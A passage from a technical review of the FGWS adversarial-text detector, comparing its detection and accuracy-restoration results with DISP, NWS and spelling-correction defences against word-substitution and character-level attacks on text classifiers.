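| Attack and dataset | FGWS, usual | FGWS, extended | Low-score baseline, usual | Low-score baseline, extended |
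|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, SST-2 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 31.2 |
| TextFooler, AG News | 83.0 | 84.8 | 95.2 | 82.0 |
| BAE, SST-2 | 37.6 | 20.4 | 45.1 | 12.8 |
| BAE, AG News | 64.7 | 72.6 | 96.0 | 79.2 |

Against the usual attacks, the baseline beat FGWS in all four cases without replacing any words, so closeness to the boundary alone is enough to find many of these texts. When the attacks continued, the baseline did worse in all four cases, while FGWS's performance stayed about the same or improved in three. Its replacements therefore add information that the original score does not contain.

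A likely reason is that moving away from the boundary has two opposite effects on FGWS. The detector has to undo more of the attack before the score falls, but the score also starts higher and can fall further. BAE on SST-2 is the exception, with a drop from 37.6% to 20.4%. BAE's substitutes are often common words, so FGWS may have found too few of them to repair a text further from the boundary.

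### What a flag means

FGWS can flag a text even when the predicted class stays the same. For example, if γ is 0.2 and the score of the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.65, FGWS flags the text. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.52 to 0.45 changes the predicted class, but FGWS doesn't flag the text because the score fell by only 0.07.

The score change also can't exceed f(X)_y, because f(X')_y can't be negative. In the comedy example the maximum was 0.563, and the score change came within 0.001 of it. An unaltered text's score can start at 1 and fall further than that, so a bad replacement in an unaltered text can produce a larger score change than a perfect repair of an attacked one.

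The limit is tighter when there are more than two classes, because the winning class may have a score below 0.5. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a CNN classed an AG News text about a voter registration website as business with a score of 0.913. After PWWS changed "publishing" to "publication", the CNN classed it as science and technology with a score of only 0.338. If γ were 0.35, FGWS could not flag this text even if it restored the original word.

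FGWS gives one result for the whole text. It makes all its replacements at once and measures their combined effect, so the score change can't be traced to any one replacement. The words that differ between X and X' are not a reliable list of the attacker's changes either. They match those changes in the comedy review, but in the "undecomposed" review they include "identifying" and "stoop", which the reviewer wrote, and omit "stop" and "tremendous", which PWWS inserted.

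### How often the replacements restore the correct label

Besides flagging attacks, FGWS produces a text that the classifier may label correctly. Mozes and colleagues measured this as restored accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the attacked texts after FGWS rewrites them. They compared FGWS with DISP, which uses one BERT-based model to find altered words and another to recover the originals. The table gives accuracy in percent for RoBERTa. Without an attack, RoBERTa scored 93.4% on the IMDb test set and 94.9% on SST-2.

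| Dataset | Attack | Under attack | After DISP | After FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RANDOM | 87.3 | 89.2 | 91.0 |
| IMDb | PRIORITIZED | 41.5 | 81.0 | 85.9 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 47.7 | 74.1 | 80.6 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 41.0 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| SST-2 | RANDOM | 87.2 | 86.6 | 90.0 |
| SST-2 | PRIORITIZED | 68.9 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 40.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

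On IMDb, FGWS raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 41.0% to 75.4%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost. It recovered about 86% of the loss from PRIORITIZED on IMDb, but Mozes and colleagues used that attack to tune δ. Against the genetic attack on SST-2, it recovered only about 39%.

FGWS restored more accuracy than DISP in all eight tests. However, both datasets have only two classes, which makes restoration easier because any rewrite that moves an attacked text out of the wrong class moves it into the correct one. With four classes, as in AG News, the text could end up in another wrong class.

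### Comparison with naive word substitution

Mozes and colleagues also compared FGWS with a simpler method, naive word substitution (NWS), to test whether word frequencies are a useful guide. NWS replaces only out-of-vocabulary words, choosing each replacement at random from a set of related words that occur in the training data. It then uses the score change in the same way.

FGWS had the higher F1 in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered four attacks on a CNN and an LSTM across both datasets. The table shows half of the comparisons. The shares of unseen substitutes are estimates, calculated as in the previous section.

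| Victim and dataset | Attack | Unseen substitutes (estimate) | F1, NWS | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDb | Genetic | 5% | 37.9 | 83.5 |
| CNN, IMDb | PWWS | 11% | 45.4 | 83.9 |
| CNN, IMDb | PRIORITIZED | 15% | 71.5 | 89.3 |
| CNN, IMDb | RANDOM | 20% | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | PWWS | 27% | 55.9 | 63.4 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | PRIORITIZED | 32% | 54.9 | 67.3 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | Genetic | 35% | 51.2 | 62.8 |
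| LSTM, SST-2 | RANDOM | 47% | 69.2 | 62.2 |

The largest difference between NWS and FGWS in the table is for the genetic attack on the IMDb CNN, where NWS has an F1 score of 37.9 and FGWS has 83.5. If both methods flagged 10% of unaltered texts, these scores correspond to true positive rates of about 26% and 79%. Only about 5% of the attack's substitutes were missing from the training data, so NWS had nothing to replace in most of the attacked reviews. On the same CNN, the F1 of NWS rose with the share of unseen substitutes.

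This comparison doesn't isolate the value of choosing the most frequent candidate, because NWS both selects fewer suspect words than FGWS and chooses their replacements at random. A fairer test would give both methods the same suspect words and vary only the replacements. NWS's low F1 on IMDb is probably due more to selecting fewer words than to replacing them at random, since a better replacement can't help with a word that NWS never considers.

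NWS had a higher F1 than FGWS twice, both times under the RANDOM attack on SST-2, where nearly half of the substitutes were unseen. Its F1 was 69.2 compared with 62.2 on the LSTM, and 71.4 compared with 69.2 on the CNN. FGWS still restored slightly more accuracy in both cases. On the LSTM, accuracy rose from 73.4% under attack to 79.3% with NWS and 80.5% with FGWS.

So FGWS repaired more texts than NWS but detected attacks less well, probably because it also changes more unaltered texts. NWS never replaces a word that is in the training vocabulary. FGWS can, so it needs a higher γ to keep the same rate of false alarms, and the score change for some correctly repaired texts may then fall below that threshold.

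## Why character-level edits escape synonym replacement

The unseen substitutes that NWS and FGWS repaired on SST-2 were real English words missing from the training data, so both methods could look up related words for them. A misspelled word is usually missing from the training data too, but it is also missing from the thesaurus. FGWS can therefore find the word the attacker changed but has no replacement for it.

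### One misspelling, step by step

Suppose a classifier rates the review "the acting is terrible" negative. An attacker changes the letter l to the digit 1, and the classifier rates "the acting is terrib1e" positive with a score of 0.60. The scores are invented, but the steps are those of the algorithm:

1. FGWS submits the text. The predicted class y is "positive", and f(X)_y = 0.60.
2. "Terrib1e" never occurs in the training data, so φ = 0, the lowest possible value, and FGWS treats the word as suspect at any δ above 0.
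3. WordNet has no entry for "terrib1e". GloVe has vectors only for strings that occurred often enough in its own training text, and "terrib1e" is probably not one of them. The candidate set S(x) is empty.
4. FGWS leaves the word as it is, so X' is identical to X.
5. The second query returns 0.60 again, and the score change is zero.

No allowed value of the decision threshold γ flags this text. Mozes and colleagues restrict γ to between 0 and 1, and even at γ = 0 their method flags a text only if its score falls.

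The selection step correctly picked the word that the attacker had altered, as it nearly always will for a misspelling. The replacement step failed.

A longer review normally contains other rare words, which FGWS also replaces. These replacements may change the score regardless of the misspelling, and an attacked text near the decision boundary needs only a small change in score to cross it. So FGWS should catch some misspelled texts by chance, more often in long reviews than in single sentences.

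### Misspellings with and without neighbours

Whether S(x) is empty depends on the particular misspelling. Two of the unattacked IMDb reviews that Mozes and colleagues print contain the reviewers' own spelling mistakes. One reviewer complains of "cheesey slow mo cinematography", and FGWS changed "cheesey" to "cheesy". Another writes that a musician "has become a little podgey", and FGWS did not change "podgey", although it replaced nine other words in the same review.

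WordNet probably lists neither "cheesey" nor "podgey". People probably write "cheesey" often enough for GloVe to have a vector for it, and that vector probably lies close to the one for "cheesy" because the two words appear in the same contexts. "Podgey" either has no vector or has no neighbour that is more common in the training reviews. An attacker has good reason to prefer misspellings like "podgey", and they are easy to find because a long word has few common typos but hundreds of possible one-letter edits that hardly anyone has ever typed.

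FGWS can replace words that never appear in the training data. In the "podgey" review, it also changed "driers", which has a φ of 0.00, to "dryer", which occurs about four times in the training data. "Driers" has replacement candidates because it is an English word.

FGWS fails differently when an edit produces another real word. Changing "fun" to "fin", for example, turns "a fun film" into "a fin film". If "fin" is rare enough to be suspect, FGWS finds candidates, but they are related to "fin" rather than "fun". WordNet lists "fin" among the names for the number five, and its neighbours in GloVe probably relate to fish or aircraft. FGWS might well produce "a five film", which would not restore the praise.

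The selection step of FGWS also fails when an edit produces a common word, because it selects only rare words. "The acting is so bed" contains no rare word, though most readers would take "bed" as a typo for "bad". An inserted space can have the same effect, since "hopeless" becomes "hope less" and both halves are common words.

### What a misspelling does to the classifier's input

Character-level attacks don't need synonyms. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes two of the simplest methods, shuffling a word's inner letters and replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The DeepWordBug attack (2018) ranks words by importance to the prediction, much as TextFooler does, and then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the most important ones.

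TextBugger, another attack from 2018, combines character-level edits with word substitutions. According to *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (2021), it inserts spaces, deletes and swaps letters, substitutes look-alikes such as 0 for o, and replaces whole words with their nearest neighbours in an embedding. In *TextBugger* (2018), the attack changed about 6 words per text in a collection of online comments averaging 55 words.

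A one-letter edit can matter so much because classifiers don't process letters directly. Older ones such as the CNN and the LSTM have a fixed list of whole words and usually convert any word outside it into the same "unknown" token. Such a classifier treats "terrib1e" as an unknown word and loses the strongest evidence that the review is negative. Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, point out that the unknown token can itself influence the prediction considerably.

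BERT and RoBERTa use subword tokenization instead. They have a fixed list of word pieces, and they split any word that isn't on the list into pieces that are. A common word like "terrible" is normally a single piece, whose embedding the model has learned from many sentences. "Terrib1e" is split into fragments, perhaps "ter", "rib", "1" and "e". The model may still infer the meaning from these, but that sequence is rare in its training data, and fragments such as "rib" have unrelated meanings. *Modeling the Attack* attributes the effect of character-level edits on a model to this disruption of tokenization.

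Misspelling a word has nearly the same effect on the classifier as deleting it, but people can still read the word. An attacker who can misspell words could rank them as TextFooler does and then misspell the top-ranked one, without having to find a synonym that changes the classifier's score enough.

Subword tokenization also means that the classifier receives word fragments, while FGWS counts whole words. "Terrib1e" therefore has a count of zero even if all its fragments are common. Counting fragments instead would make the misspelling harder to detect, because it might contain no rare fragments.

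### Why FGWS can't simply flag unseen words

FGWS reliably finds the misspelled word, but flagging every text that contains an unseen word, without trying a replacement, would also flag ordinary texts. For example, Mozes and colleagues give a φ of 0.00 for "speech" in one unaltered SST-2 text. SST-2's training set is small, so it lacks even some common words.

Longer texts would be more likely to trigger false alarms. Suppose 1% of the words in ordinary text are unseen and occur independently. A 20-word sentence then has an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99^20), and a 161-word review, the median length for IMDb, has an 80% chance. FGWS is set to allow a false positive rate of about 10%.

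Flagging only the unseen words that have no candidates would be more selective, since "speech" and "driers" would not be flagged, but names and honest typos still would be. The "podgey" review is signed by an "iain", a name that FGWS also left unchanged. One unaltered SST-2 text describes a video as "interspliced with footage", and FGWS replaced five words around the coinage "interspliced" but not the coinage itself. No attacker wrote any of these three words, but presumably they all lack usable candidates.

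The score change is supposed to separate honest rare words from an attacker's, but without a replacement it is zero for both.

### FGWS on attacks that include misspellings

Mozes and colleagues say in their limitations section that FGWS "solely focuses on word-level attacks". Most later comparisons test only these attacks. In *TextShield*, for instance, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare their detector with FGWS on four attacks that all swap whole words.

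Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, include TextBugger and DeepWordBug but report no FGWS results for them. They explain that FGWS fails to find synonyms for some words when only characters change. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also omits these results and gives the same reason.

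Leaving these cells empty is a slightly odd way to report a failure, because FGWS still runs when a word has no synonym. It skips the word and returns a score change as usual. The empty cells make the detector look inapplicable, when it probably would have scored poorly.

The same two papers show that these attacks can be detected. The detector of Mosca and colleagues, which deletes words one at a time, had an F1 of 90.3% on DeepWordBug attacks against a BERT classifier on AG News. Zhang and colleagues' own detector, which masks each word and has a language model fill the gap, reached 94.0%. Neither detector needs a synonym for the misspelled word. Both still did a little better on TextFooler, with F1 scores of 97.1% and 98.5%.

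Ge and colleagues did run FGWS on TextBugger, with SST-2 and IMDb texts. They compared it with three other defences:

- ScRNN, a neural spelling corrector that Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton published in 2019.
- BERT-Defense (2021), which searches for the most sensible sentence that a garbled text could have come from.
- UMPS, their own system, which first repairs unknown words and then replaces influential words with synonyms.

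The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent. BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

| Victim and dataset | No attack | Under TextBugger | FGWS | ScRNN | BERT-Defense | UMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, SST-2 | 84.5 | 23.4 | 37.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 81.7 | 33.2 | 50.5 | 73.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 90.1 | 28.1 | 39.1 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
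| CNN, IMDb | 90.7 | 9.5 | 49.8 | 80.8 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 86.9 | 16.3 | 57.4 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| BERT, IMDb | 93.6 | 14.8 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 88.3 |

Against TextBugger, FGWS came last in every row, recovering 18 to 36% of the lost accuracy on SST-2 and 50 to 58% on IMDb. Against the genetic attack in the same experiments, it recovered 67 to 75% on SST-2 and 76 to 90% on IMDb. The detector was therefore working, but it was much less effective against TextBugger.

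FGWS had some success, probably because TextBugger mixes word substitutions with character-level edits. FGWS can undo the substitutions, and undoing one change may be enough to restore the label. FGWS may also sometimes succeed by luck in long texts, which would fit its better results on IMDb, but Ge and colleagues don't test this.

These figures measure repair and don't give the rate at which FGWS would flag the texts. Ge and colleagues also report a "detection success rate", by which they mean the share of successful attacks that a defence undoes. They say FGWS undid 41.9% of TextBugger's successful attacks on BERT on SST-2, which is hard to believe. TextBugger lowered the classifier's accuracy by 62 points, so undoing 41.9% of that should have raised accuracy by about 26 points, but it rose by only 11. FGWS would have had to cause errors on 15 points' worth of texts that were still correctly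 classified, yet it lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by only 3.9 points.

A purely character-level attack would be a cleaner test. Ge and colleagues generated texts with one, DeepWordBug, but dropped it from the defence experiments because it succeeded too rarely. The claim that FGWS completely misses a lone misspelling therefore follows from how the algorithm works, and nobody in these comparisons measured it directly.

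### Correcting the spelling first

The obvious fix is to run a spelling corrector on the text before it reaches the classifier. If the corrector changes "terrib1e" back to "terrible", it undoes the attack before FGWS runs.

Zhu and colleagues limit their 2026 tests to word substitutions because, they say, spell-checkers often filter out character-level attacks easily. The papers they cite for this are about attacks, and they don't test a spell-checker themselves. Results for the spell-checker ScRNN allow a rough check of the claim. ScRNN recovered 79 to 82% of the accuracy lost to TextBugger on SST-2, and 87 to 91% on IMDb.

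Spelling correction does often undo character-level edits, but "easily" overstates how well it works. With ScRNN, BERT still misclassified 23.2% of the attacked SST-2 texts, compared with 9.9% without an attack. On IMDb the error rate also roughly doubled, from 6.4% to 13.1%. Some of the remaining errors may come from TextBugger's word substitutions, which no spell-checker should be expected to fix, so the result for misspellings alone could be better. But ScRNN is a trained neural network that, according to Ge and colleagues, does better than off-the-shelf spelling correction, so an ordinary spell-checker would presumably leave more errors.

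The attacks also seem to have targeted the classifiers without the corrector. An attacker who queries the corrector and classifier together gets scores for the corrected text, and can keep trying edits until the corrector misses one or changes it to the wrong word. These experiments don't show how well ScRNN would resist such an attack.

Spelling correction also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts, by 0.4 to 2.7 points with ScRNN and by 2.5 to 3.8 points with BERT-Defense. Zhang and colleagues point out that a spell-checked text doesn't necessarily look like normal text.

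A spelling corrector also can't replace FGWS. The genetic attack uses correctly spelled words, and on SST-2 ScRNN recovered only 22 to 26% of the accuracy lost to it. A defender who expects both character-level edits and word substitutions needs both methods.

Running the corrector before FGWS can hide an attack, even though the classifier then labels the text correctly. If FGWS receives only the corrected review, it compares "the acting is terrible" with its own rewritten version, finds little or no change in score, and doesn't flag the text. To detect the attack, the defender would have to take f(X)_y from the raw text and f(X')_y from the text after both correction and replacement. In the example, the score for "positive" would then fall from 0.60 to almost nothing.

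Used this way, the corrector becomes another replacement step. It would also solve much of the problem with accidental typos, because correcting "podgey" to "podgy" should hardly change the score.

### Finding the intended word by its spelling

A smaller change would be to keep FGWS and fill the empty candidate set with words of similar spelling. Edit distance, the usual measure of spelling similarity, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Terrib1e" is at distance 1 from "terrible" and close to few other English words.

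Short words are harder to repair. If an attacker changes "fun" to "fxn", the words one edit away include "fun", "fan" and "fin". FGWS would pick whichever of these is most common in the training reviews. Choosing the right word in "a fxn film" requires some context.

UMPS combines the two sources of information. It masks every word for which GloVe has no vector, and a version of RoBERTa proposes eight words that fit each gap. UMPS then picks the proposal whose spelling is closest to the original string by Jaro-Winkler similarity. The Jaro part of this measure is

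J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

where a and b are the lengths of the two strings, m is the number of letters they share at roughly the same positions, and t is half the number of those letters that are out of order. In the usual version, Winkler's addition raises the result by 0.1 × (1 − J) for each letter that the strings share at the start, up to four letters.

In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, the misspelled word is "flim" and the proposals include "video", "film" and "movie". "Film" shares all four letters with "flim", with two of them swapped, so J = (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.917. The shared first letter raises this to 0.925. "Video" and "movie" both score 0.48, and UMPS correctly picks "film".

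The method works only if the right word is among RoBERTa's eight candidates. For "terrib1e", the correct word "terrible" would score 0.95. But if RoBERTa proposed "terrific" and "horrible" without "terrible", UMPS would choose "terrific" (0.85) over "horrible" (0.75), because the measure gives higher scores to words with the same beginning. This would turn an insult into a compliment, which helps the attacker. Such cases may be uncommon, given that UMPS had the highest accuracy in every row of the table, but mistakes in sentiment words do the most harm.

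UMPS still replaces influential words with WordNet synonyms in its second stage, which would have the same gap as FGWS if misspellings reached it. In *TextShield*, Shen and colleagues find suspect words through the classifier's gradients, which doesn't require correct spelling, but their corrector then replaces each word with its most frequent WordNet synonym. Their detector could flag "terrib1e", but the corrector would have no synonym to replace it with.

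### A placeholder in place of a synonym

FGWS could also replace a suspect word that has no candidates with a placeholder, such as the mask token used in BERT's training. A placeholder can replace any word and doesn't require a dictionary.

The placeholder may not help with the CNN and the LSTM. They already convert "terrib1e" to the unknown token, so replacing it with that token doesn't change the input, and the score change is still zero.

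If the fragments of an altered word were pushing BERT towards the wrong class, replacing them with a mask lowers the score for that class. But in "clever plot, terrib1e acting", the attack works mainly by hiding the word "terrible" from BERT, and a mask hides it too. Masking helps most when the rest of the text still supports the right class.

Detectors that rely on masking still do reasonably well against DeepWordBug. They can also mask words other than the misspelled one, and masking "clever" in that sentence could move the prediction back towards negative.

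### Recovering words from their context with DISP

DISP, the detector that Mozes and colleagues compared with FGWS, avoids the empty candidate set. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019). DISP uses two BERT-based models. The first checks every token for signs of alteration. The second estimates the original word's embedding from the surrounding words, and DISP then chooses a real word whose embedding is close to the estimate.

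DISP predicts the replacement from the context, so it doesn't have to look up "terrib1e". It can recover a word from "the acting is ___" whatever string fills the gap. It also doesn't depend on word frequency, so it could in principle flag "bed" in "the acting is so bed", which FGWS would miss.

Zhou and colleagues had to train DISP on altered texts, including both character-level edits and word substitutions, whereas FGWS needs only word counts and a few tuned settings. Zhu and colleagues object to the work of preparing such data, and say detectors trained on attacks often perform poorly on attacks that weren't in their training data.

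DISP can also make strange replacements. In one text, it replaced "interspliced" with a comma. In the "cheesey" review, it left the misspelling alone and changed "i d sooner watch" to "i would sooner watch", apparently because the dataset had lost its apostrophes and the stray "d" looked like tampering. Neither change affected the predicted class. Two examples are too few to judge DISP's accuracy, but they show that it can miss misspellings even though it was trained on them.

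Mozes and colleagues acknowledge that DISP is a more general detector than FGWS. But all four attacks they test swap whole words, so their comparison does not measure DISP's ability to handle misspellings. Ge and colleagues cite FGWS's better results as if they applied in general, and include FGWS but not DISP among their baselines. DISP might well have been the stronger baseline on TextBugger, where FGWS did worst of all the defences.

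## Detection rates against rare and common substitutes

Mozes and colleagues' 2021 comparison with DISP is the first real test of FGWS on attacks that swap whole words, though it doesn't cover misspellings. FGWS did well, but most of the substitutes in those attacks were rare. FGWS has scored much lower on later attacks that also use common words.

### FGWS and DISP in 2021

Mozes and colleagues ran both detectors on four attacks against RoBERTa. They counted only adversarial examples that had changed the label. To balance adversarial and unaltered texts, they drew a random set of unaltered texts of equal size, repeated this 10,000 times, and averaged the scores. The figures are percentages.

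| Dataset | Attack | True positive rate, DISP | True positive rate, FGWS | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RANDOM | 63.6 | 83.5 | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| IMDb | PRIORITIZED | 87.8 | 92.0 | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| IMDb | Genetic | 70.4 | 81.5 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| IMDb | PWWS | 66.2 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 82.3 |
| SST-2 | RANDOM | 66.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| SST-2 | PRIORITIZED | 69.1 | 74.7 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
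| SST-2 | Genetic | 57.2 | 57.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 59.6 | 65.6 | 69.6 | 74.2 |

The comparison is fair in one important respect, which is that both detectors flagged nearly the same share of unaltered texts on each dataset.

The paper's abstract reports F1 scores of up to 91.4% for FGWS and a lead over DISP of up to 13.0 points, both from the simple baseline attacks. The 91.4% is for PRIORITIZED, which Mozes and colleagues also used to tune FGWS. The 13.0 points are for RANDOM on IMDb, where RANDOM fooled RoBERTa on only about 120 of the 2,000 reviews. Against the two more sophisticated attacks, PWWS and the genetic attack, FGWS led DISP by about 7 points on IMDb. On SST-2, it led by 4.6 points against PWWS and tied with DISP against the genetic attack.

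DISP outperformed FGWS only against RANDOM on SST-2, and that difference doesn't mean much either. The attack succeeded on about 140 texts, and DISP caught roughly seven more of them than FGWS did.

Still, FGWS is much simpler than DISP, and it mostly matched or beat it. This is good evidence that word frequency was a useful signal against the attacks of the time.

### The benchmark behind the later figures

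Most later FGWS figures come from the benchmark that Yoo and colleagues released in 2022. They generated the attacks in advance because generating them again for each new detector is slow. TF-adj took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples on IMDb. The benchmark covers four attacks (PWWS, TextFooler, TF-adj and BAE), four datasets and four classifiers. Yoo and colleagues report detection results for BERT and RoBERTa.

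Their main test works as follows:

1. Draw two sets of test texts that don't overlap.
2. Attack every text in one set that the classifier labels correctly, and keep the successful attacks.
3. Use the other set as the unaltered texts, with roughly as many of them as there are adversarial examples.
4. Set each detector's threshold so that it flags 10% of the unaltered texts.
5. Repeat with three random seeds and average the results.

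Mozes and colleagues had instead taken the unaltered and attacked texts from the same set, so the test could include both an adversarial example and its original. Yoo and colleagues also ran that version, and the true positive rates of FGWS hardly changed. On IMDb with BERT, FGWS caught 82.6% of TextFooler's examples instead of 84.6%.

FGWS was run with Mozes and colleagues' code, but its frequency threshold δ was tuned separately for each attack on held-out examples of that attack. This gives FGWS more help than the original setup, which tuned δ on PRIORITIZED alone.

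The table gives the results for BERT in percent, with the true positive rate first and the AUC second in each cell. TF-adj has no result on SST-2 because it succeeded too rarely.

| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | TF-adj | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.2 / 90.8 | 84.6 / 87.1 | 72.6 / 78.4 | 62.1 / 70.9 |
| Yelp | 88.9 / 91.0 | 84.6 / 87.0 | 79.7 / 82.3 | 62.4 / 70.3 |
| AG News | 91.0 / 90.8 | 82.4 / 84.2 | 63.8 / 71.9 | 64.3 / 71.3 |
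| SST-2 | 79.9 / 86.7 | 60.8 / 73.6 | – | 34.7 / 60.3 |

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 comparison gives nearly the same results. On IMDb, Yelp and AG News, they report an AUC for FGWS of about 91 on PWWS, 84 to 88 on TextFooler, 73 to 82 on TF-adj and 70 to 72 on BAE. But these results don't independently confirm the 2022 ones, because they come from the same benchmark and the same kind of classifier, and 24 of the 36 FGWS figures match the 2022 figures to the decimal. The other 12 differ by at most one point.

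Yin and colleagues ran their own experiments, so their results are better support. In their tests, FGWS caught 64.7% of BAE's examples on AG News and 37.6% on SST-2, close to the 64.3% and 34.7% here.

The agreement with the 2021 paper is much worse. With RoBERTa on IMDb, FGWS caught 76.4% of PWWS's examples in Mozes and colleagues' test and 92.1% in Yoo and colleagues' test. On SST-2, it caught 65.6% and 80.8%. Tuning δ on PWWS probably accounts for some of the difference. The attack software may account for more, because Mozes and colleagues adapted the original PWWS code while Yoo and colleagues used the TextAttack version. Since results for the same attack, dataset and type of classifier can differ by about 15 points, small differences between papers shouldn't be taken seriously.

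### Why detection is worse on SST-2

FGWS has a lower true positive rate on SST-2 than on IMDb for every attack in both tables. Yoo and colleagues suspect that SST-2's short texts are the cause, but they don't test this, so the reasons below are inference.

A short text contains fewer substitutes, so FGWS has fewer chances to undo one. The figures from Jin and colleagues imply that TextFooler changed about 3 words in a Rotten Tomatoes sentence and about 13 in an IMDb review. If FGWS had an independent 50% chance of undoing each swap, it would miss all 3 in 1 case out of 8 and all 13 in 1 case out of 8,192. Real swaps aren't independent, and undoing one isn't always enough, so the true difference must be smaller.

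Scores for unaltered texts are also less stable when the texts are short. A 16-word review may contain a single word of praise, and if FGWS replaces that word badly, the score can fall sharply. Keeping false alarms at 10% then requires a higher decision threshold γ, so FGWS misses more attacks. Mosca and colleagues give a similar explanation for their detector's trouble with Rotten Tomatoes, where a few ordinary words can matter as much to the prediction as an attacker's substitutes.

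However, FGWS caught about as many attacks on AG News as on IMDb, even though AG News texts are much shorter, with a median of 44 words against 161. Perhaps length only matters once a text is very short. Or part of the problem may be the SST-2 training data, which has about a fifth of IMDb's vocabulary, so FGWS treats more ordinary words as rare. Comparing long and short texts within one dataset would help to separate these explanations.

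### Substitutes that need not be rare

BAE's substitutes come from BERT and can be rare or common. FGWS has its lowest AUC against BAE on every dataset in the benchmark. Yoo and colleagues tuned δ on BAE examples, so poor tuning can't be the main reason for the low AUC.

Mosca and colleagues set a harder test. They tuned δ only on PWWS and then kept it fixed for all other attacks, which is closer to the position of a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect. Their main victim classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. IGA is a later variant of the genetic attack. The results for FGWS, in percent, were:

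| Dataset | Attack | True positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 82.7 | 89.5 |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| IMDb | IGA | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| IMDb | BAE | 50.2 | 65.6 |
| AG News | PWWS | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 79.4 | 87.0 |
| AG News | IGA | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| AG News | BAE | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 67.8 | 78.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | IGA | 55.2 | 68.1 |
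| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 18.5 | 29.4 |

On Rotten Tomatoes, FGWS missed more than four out of five of BAE's examples. Short texts and common substitutes presumably both contributed.

One entry in the table is uncertain. Mosca and colleagues print the true positive rate for BAE on IMDb as 50.2% in one place and 55.2% in another, with the same F1 both times. When a test has equal numbers of adversarial and unaltered texts,

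F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. An F1 of 65.6% implies a false positive rate of about 3% if FGWS caught 50.2%, and about 13% if it caught 55.2%. The other three attacks on IMDb imply 2 to 4%, so 50.2% is probably right. It also follows that FGWS ran at a stricter setting here than in Yoo and colleagues' test, which explains some of the gap between 50.2% and their 62.1%.

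Changing the classifier affected detection much less than changing the attack. Against PWWS on IMDb, FGWS had an F1 of 89.8% with BERT, 86.3% with a CNN and 80.0% with an LSTM. Switching the attack from PWWS to BAE lowered F1 by 24 points on IMDb, 34 on AG News and nearly 50 on Rotten Tomatoes.

FGWS probably misses many of BAE's substitutes because they are too common for it to select. Even when a substitute is rare enough to be selected, the original word may not be among the candidates for replacing it, because BAE doesn't require its substitutes to be synonyms. If BAE changes "good" to a rare word that merely fits the sentence, that word's synonyms may not include "good".

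Zhu and colleagues say instead that FGWS struggles with the words BAE inserts. BAE can insert words, but Zhu and colleagues used attacked texts from Yoo and colleagues, who describe BAE only as a source of replacements. The more likely explanation is that BAE's substitutes are common words.

The results for PWWS also suggest that detection depends on more than how rare the substitutes are. In the earlier measurements on IMDb, PWWS and TextFooler both lowered the log frequency φ by an average of about 2.5 per swap. Yet on SST-2, FGWS caught 79.9% of PWWS's examples and only 60.8% of TextFooler's. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, where FGWS can usually find the original word again. TextFooler uses an adjusted version of GloVe, where FGWS also looks. But TextFooler chooses among up to 50 neighbours of a word, while FGWS looks up only a few, so FGWS is probably less likely to find the original.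 The comparison is rough because the φ figures and the detection rates come from different experiments, but frequency alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 19 points.

Mosca et al. and Yoo et al. each introduced a rival detector. FGWS beat the rival on F1 in 5 of 28 comparisons in the first paper and 5 of 30 in the second, and all of these wins were against PWWS. FGWS therefore performs best against an attack that uses the same thesaurus as FGWS.

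TF-adj is a milder case, since its small changes don't necessarily produce a rare word. Yoo and colleagues say FGWS scores lower on both BAE and TF-adj because it relies on rare words.

### What the AUC reveals about missed attacks

In Zhu and colleagues' results for BAE on AG News, FGWS catches 65.0% of the adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 10%, but its AUC is 71.6, which is surprisingly low for that detection rate.

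The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as γ falls. The curve starts at (0, 0), ends at (1, 1), and here passes through (0.10, 0.65). If it ran in straight lines between these points, the area would be

(1 + 0.65 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.775

or 77.5 on the scale used here. A detector would score 77.5 if it could only sort texts into flagged and unflagged, and ordered the texts within each group at random. FGWS scores lower than that.

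Reading the AUC as a share of pairs shows where the loss occurs. There are four types of pair:

| Adversarial text | Unaltered text | Share of all pairs | Adversarial text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | not flagged | 0.65 × 0.90 = 58.5% | always |
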